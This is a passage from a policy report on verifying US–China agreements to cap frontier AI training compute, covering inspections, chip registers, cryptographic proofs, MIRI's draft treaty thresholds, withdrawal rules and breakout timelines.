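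Other methods would check records of what the chips did. One approach has four steps:

1. A device on the data centre's network cables records the traffic in a form that the host cannot later change.
2. The host declares which job produced each record.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. A computer with no outside connection, which both sides trust, checks those records against the declared jobs.

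*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the first step, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the random checks. If a host falsified one record in a hundred, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. These checks would not detect work done on chips the host never declared. Both sides would also have to build and inspect the trusted computers, which Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* lists as a requirement of one such scheme.

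Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring built into the chips themselves, and thought it would take another two to five years.

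Cryptographic proofs would reveal the least. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the data behind it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Proving facts about an entire large run is much harder, and the proposal for random checks keeps such proofs as a fallback until they mature.

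| Method | What it can show | When it could be ready | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Now | Little that is new |
| Inspectors | How many chips are present, and whether they are off | Now | Layout, power supply and cooling |
| Slow cables | That chips cannot easily train a large model together | Soon | How the host connects its chips |
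| Checks of recorded jobs | What declared chips did | After more development | Code and data, if the isolation fails |
| Secure processors on chips | What each chip did | Under two years to test, by the 2024 estimate | Depends on the design |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a training run obeyed a rule | Uncertain | Very little |

Shih and colleagues divide verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, inspectors belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitored chips and cables to the third. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and they want negotiators to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives the example of a claim that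 a training run follows agreed code and data.

Governments can set up a verification system before every method is ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting early with an incomplete system that has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It relies on inspectors and chip counts so that it would not depend on unfinished technology. Its limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used to train a model.

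| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much compute as the ban allows.

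The draft has no grace period for the ban, so it would apply as soon as the agreement took effect. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of them. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The limits would therefore come into force before the inventory needed to check them was complete.

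An appendix reduces this gap by taking the largest clusters first. The last column below shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100s | 28 hours |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

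Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could finish a banned run, or slightly earlier. A larger cluster in the same group could finish before inspectors arrive. One of 5,000, for example, could finish in a little over two days, but inspectors might not reach it until the tenth. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking clusters of more than 1,000 before the agreement takes effect. The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, while the treaty text allows 120 days.

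Physical inspection comes before on-chip methods. Countries would have to accept continuous checks at declared sites, at first mainly by inspectors with ongoing access to the chips, while a joint technical body developed better tools. If the body could not verify what some chips were doing, the host would have to turn them off. This protects the agreement while the tools are unfinished, but a country could lose the use of its chips without breaking any rule.

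A host would have to admit challenge inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which makes challenge inspections weaker. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused state has no vote. Scher and colleagues expect each power's own intelligence agencies to make up for much of this weakness.

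### Who is exposed at each stage

Another appendix describes six stages. The first four lead up to the full agreement, and in the last two the world would solve the safety problems and then build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What the two countries disclose | What they limit | Who is more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
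| 1 | Some data on chips and AI research | First use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Neither |
| 2 | Yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres; notice of large training runs | Nothing binding | China, while the United States keeps its lead |
| 3 | Results of tests on ways to verify chip use | Terms still under negotiation | Whichever country hosts the tests |
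| 4 | Full chip register, with inspectors on site | Training, chip production and some research | The United States, which gives up its lead |

The second stage resembles Baruch's order, because China would report where its data centres are while American companies could still train models of any size. But the United States would also have to disclose the purpose and capabilities of its most important systems, so the exposure is more balanced than in 1946.

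The balance changes at the fourth stage. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". Chinese inspectors could also examine, under supervision, the code and data for any American run that needed approval, and the country with better methods has more to lose from such inspections.

Both countries would also keep their chips in fewer, known places. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because others could more easily disable the chips if a country broke the agreement. Their draft permits military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, which would discourage governments from declaring every site.

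The appendix does not set dates for the stages or say who decides when each stage is complete. The United States could therefore stay at the second stage indefinitely, receiving Chinese reports without limiting its own training.

### Monitoring without caps

Daley considers a smaller bargain in which neither country limits its models. Each would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and could request managed access to a suspicious site.

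This avoids most of the dispute over order, because both countries take on the same obligation on the same day. It is also open to Khrushchev's objection to Open Skies, that armaments would stay as they were. Daley thinks the warning could still be worth having if neither country expects a lead to last. A country that expected to keep its lead would refuse.

Better monitoring could also increase the fear of spying. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are. Suppose a laboratory's reported chip use doubles every March and a new model appears every June. A rival could predict the next release from the March figures. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government cannot know how much the reports it shares will reveal.

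Daley proposes monitoring that passes on only what inspectors need to judge compliance. The host could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. The scanner at Votkinsk did something similar for missiles. A data centre is far more complicated than a missile canister, and Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown such filtering would work against a determined government.

Monitors would also have to detect a secret training run while it was still under way. Daley notes that if they discover the run only after its owner has copied the finished model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

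### Raising the limits and leaving the agreement

A cap needs rules for raising or ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

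An expiry date for the cap avoids an endless wait for certification, but it favours whichever country is keenest to resume. That country could let the cap lapse by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension. Finke also notes that companies could spend the last years preparing for the expiry date. Other tests have problems too, such as one based on a long period without AI accidents. Such a period would be weak evidence that larger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident.

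Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, while Scher and colleagues would require twelve months. START required six months' notice, New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty two years.

The two proposals guard against different dangers. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that acquires chips and starts building a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice of withdrawal when construction began would be free to compete by the time the data centre opened.

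Scher and colleagues worry more about a country that leaves the agreement. During its notice period, it would have to remove its large chip clusters from its territory or permanently disable them, so it would lose the chips it wanted to use. Without this rule, a country with 10,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP about 28 hours after its notice expired. But a government might reasonably ignore the rule, since it would already have decided that staying was against its vital interests.

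### An illustrative sequence

The following sequence is hypothetical and uses round numbers. It starts with facts each country can probably discover about the other anyway, and leaves the exchange of caps for chips until last. The steps follow a calendar, as they did under the INF Treaty, so neither government can delay a step by refusing to certify the one before it. The cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

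| Step | What it reveals | What a country can take back | How fast a breakout could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2: declarations | Chip totals, and sites with more than 10,000 H100s | Later updates, but not the first figures | No limit yet to break |
| Months 3–4: outside cross-checks | Little, unless a question exposes an intelligence source | Its cooperation with questions | No limit yet to break |
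| Months 5–7: baseline visits | Layout, power supply and cooling | Later visits, but not what inspectors saw | No limit yet to break |
| Months 8–12: notice of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Size and timing of the largest projects | Later notices | 12 days for a secret run on 100,000 H100s |
| From month 13: caps for eased chip controls | How declared chips are used | The cap and future chip access, but not lost time | 12 days on 1 million H100s, or 117 days on 100,000 |

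Declaring chip totals would at first give away more about China than about the United States, because China's total would show the effect of American export controls. Each government would then compare the other's declaration with satellite images, power use and sales records. It could raise discrepancies in private, as the Americans and Soviets did under SALT I.

**Baseline visits.** Suppose each country declares 40 sites and the other chooses ten to visit. If four of the 40 held more chips than declared, inspectors would have about a 70 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those four. The visits would not reveal undeclared sites. Inspectors would count the chips without examining the calculations run on them, and managed access could protect unrelated military equipment.

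**Notice of large runs.** This step is close to Daley's proposal, and it exposes whichever country makes more large runs, probably the United States. The two governments could also use these months to test recording devices at a few sites. If the devices did not work by month 13, inspectors could use slow cables instead, but sites with those cables could no longer train large models efficiently.

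**Caps for chips.** As long as China kept to the cap, the United States could let Chinese companies rent another 25,000 H100s in data centres outside China every three months. If China broke the cap after six months, the United States could cut off all 50,000. Selling the chips would be riskier. If China had one site with 100,000 H100s and bought 100,000 more, it could exceed the cap in 58 days instead of 117. Chips offered as a reward for keeping the agreement can also be used to break it, whereas American fuel oil did not help North Korea make plutonium.

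The United States would lose time it could not recover. American companies would reach the cap first and have to stop there, while Chinese companies could keep training larger models until they reached it too. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months, much of which could disappear in the first year.

China would take the earlier risk, because it would disclose its data centres and admit inspectors months before it received any chips. A small rental licence in month five, when the first inspectors arrived, would shorten that wait. The United States could cancel the licence if China turned the inspectors away.

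### Efficiency gains and copied models

Better training methods would weaken any fixed cap on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a developer would need a ninth as much. The estimate dates from 2024, and the decline may be faster now that AI does a growing share of the research.

The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to complete a banned run, and how long it would need, two years later, to match what 10²⁷ FLOP can achieve today.

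| Hidden H100s | MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Same capability two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | 130 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | 13 days |

A high cap is easier to verify because only very large hidden sites could exceed it quickly, and satellites can find sites that large. A low cap prevents more, but it requires inspectors to find clusters of 1,000 or fewer. Wiesner's curve described the same problem for missiles.

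To keep the same limit on capability, the two governments would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years. Each cut would make smaller hidden sites dangerous, so inspectors would need more access every year. A sequence that ended with a fixed cap and fixed inspection rights would soon be out of date.

Scher and colleagues would instead ban research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track many of them. But a useful idea is easier to hide than a data centre, and a single one can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Inspectors looking for such ideas would also need access to the methods that laboratories most want to protect.

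Copied models are a separate problem, because a cap on training does not affect models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using these models and limits only further training. Even that limit would be hard to enforce, since anyone could own 16 H100s without monitoring, and these would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Together, the chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights at one byte each.

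The same model would fit on a portable hard drive. If a country finished a secret run under the illustrative sequence and copied the result, the United States could end its chip rentals and inspectors could shut down the site, but neither step would remove the copies. Other governments would have to stop the run before it finished. If the run used a million H100s, they would have 12 days to stop it, and under MIRI's rules they could not send inspectors without the consent of the country they suspected.
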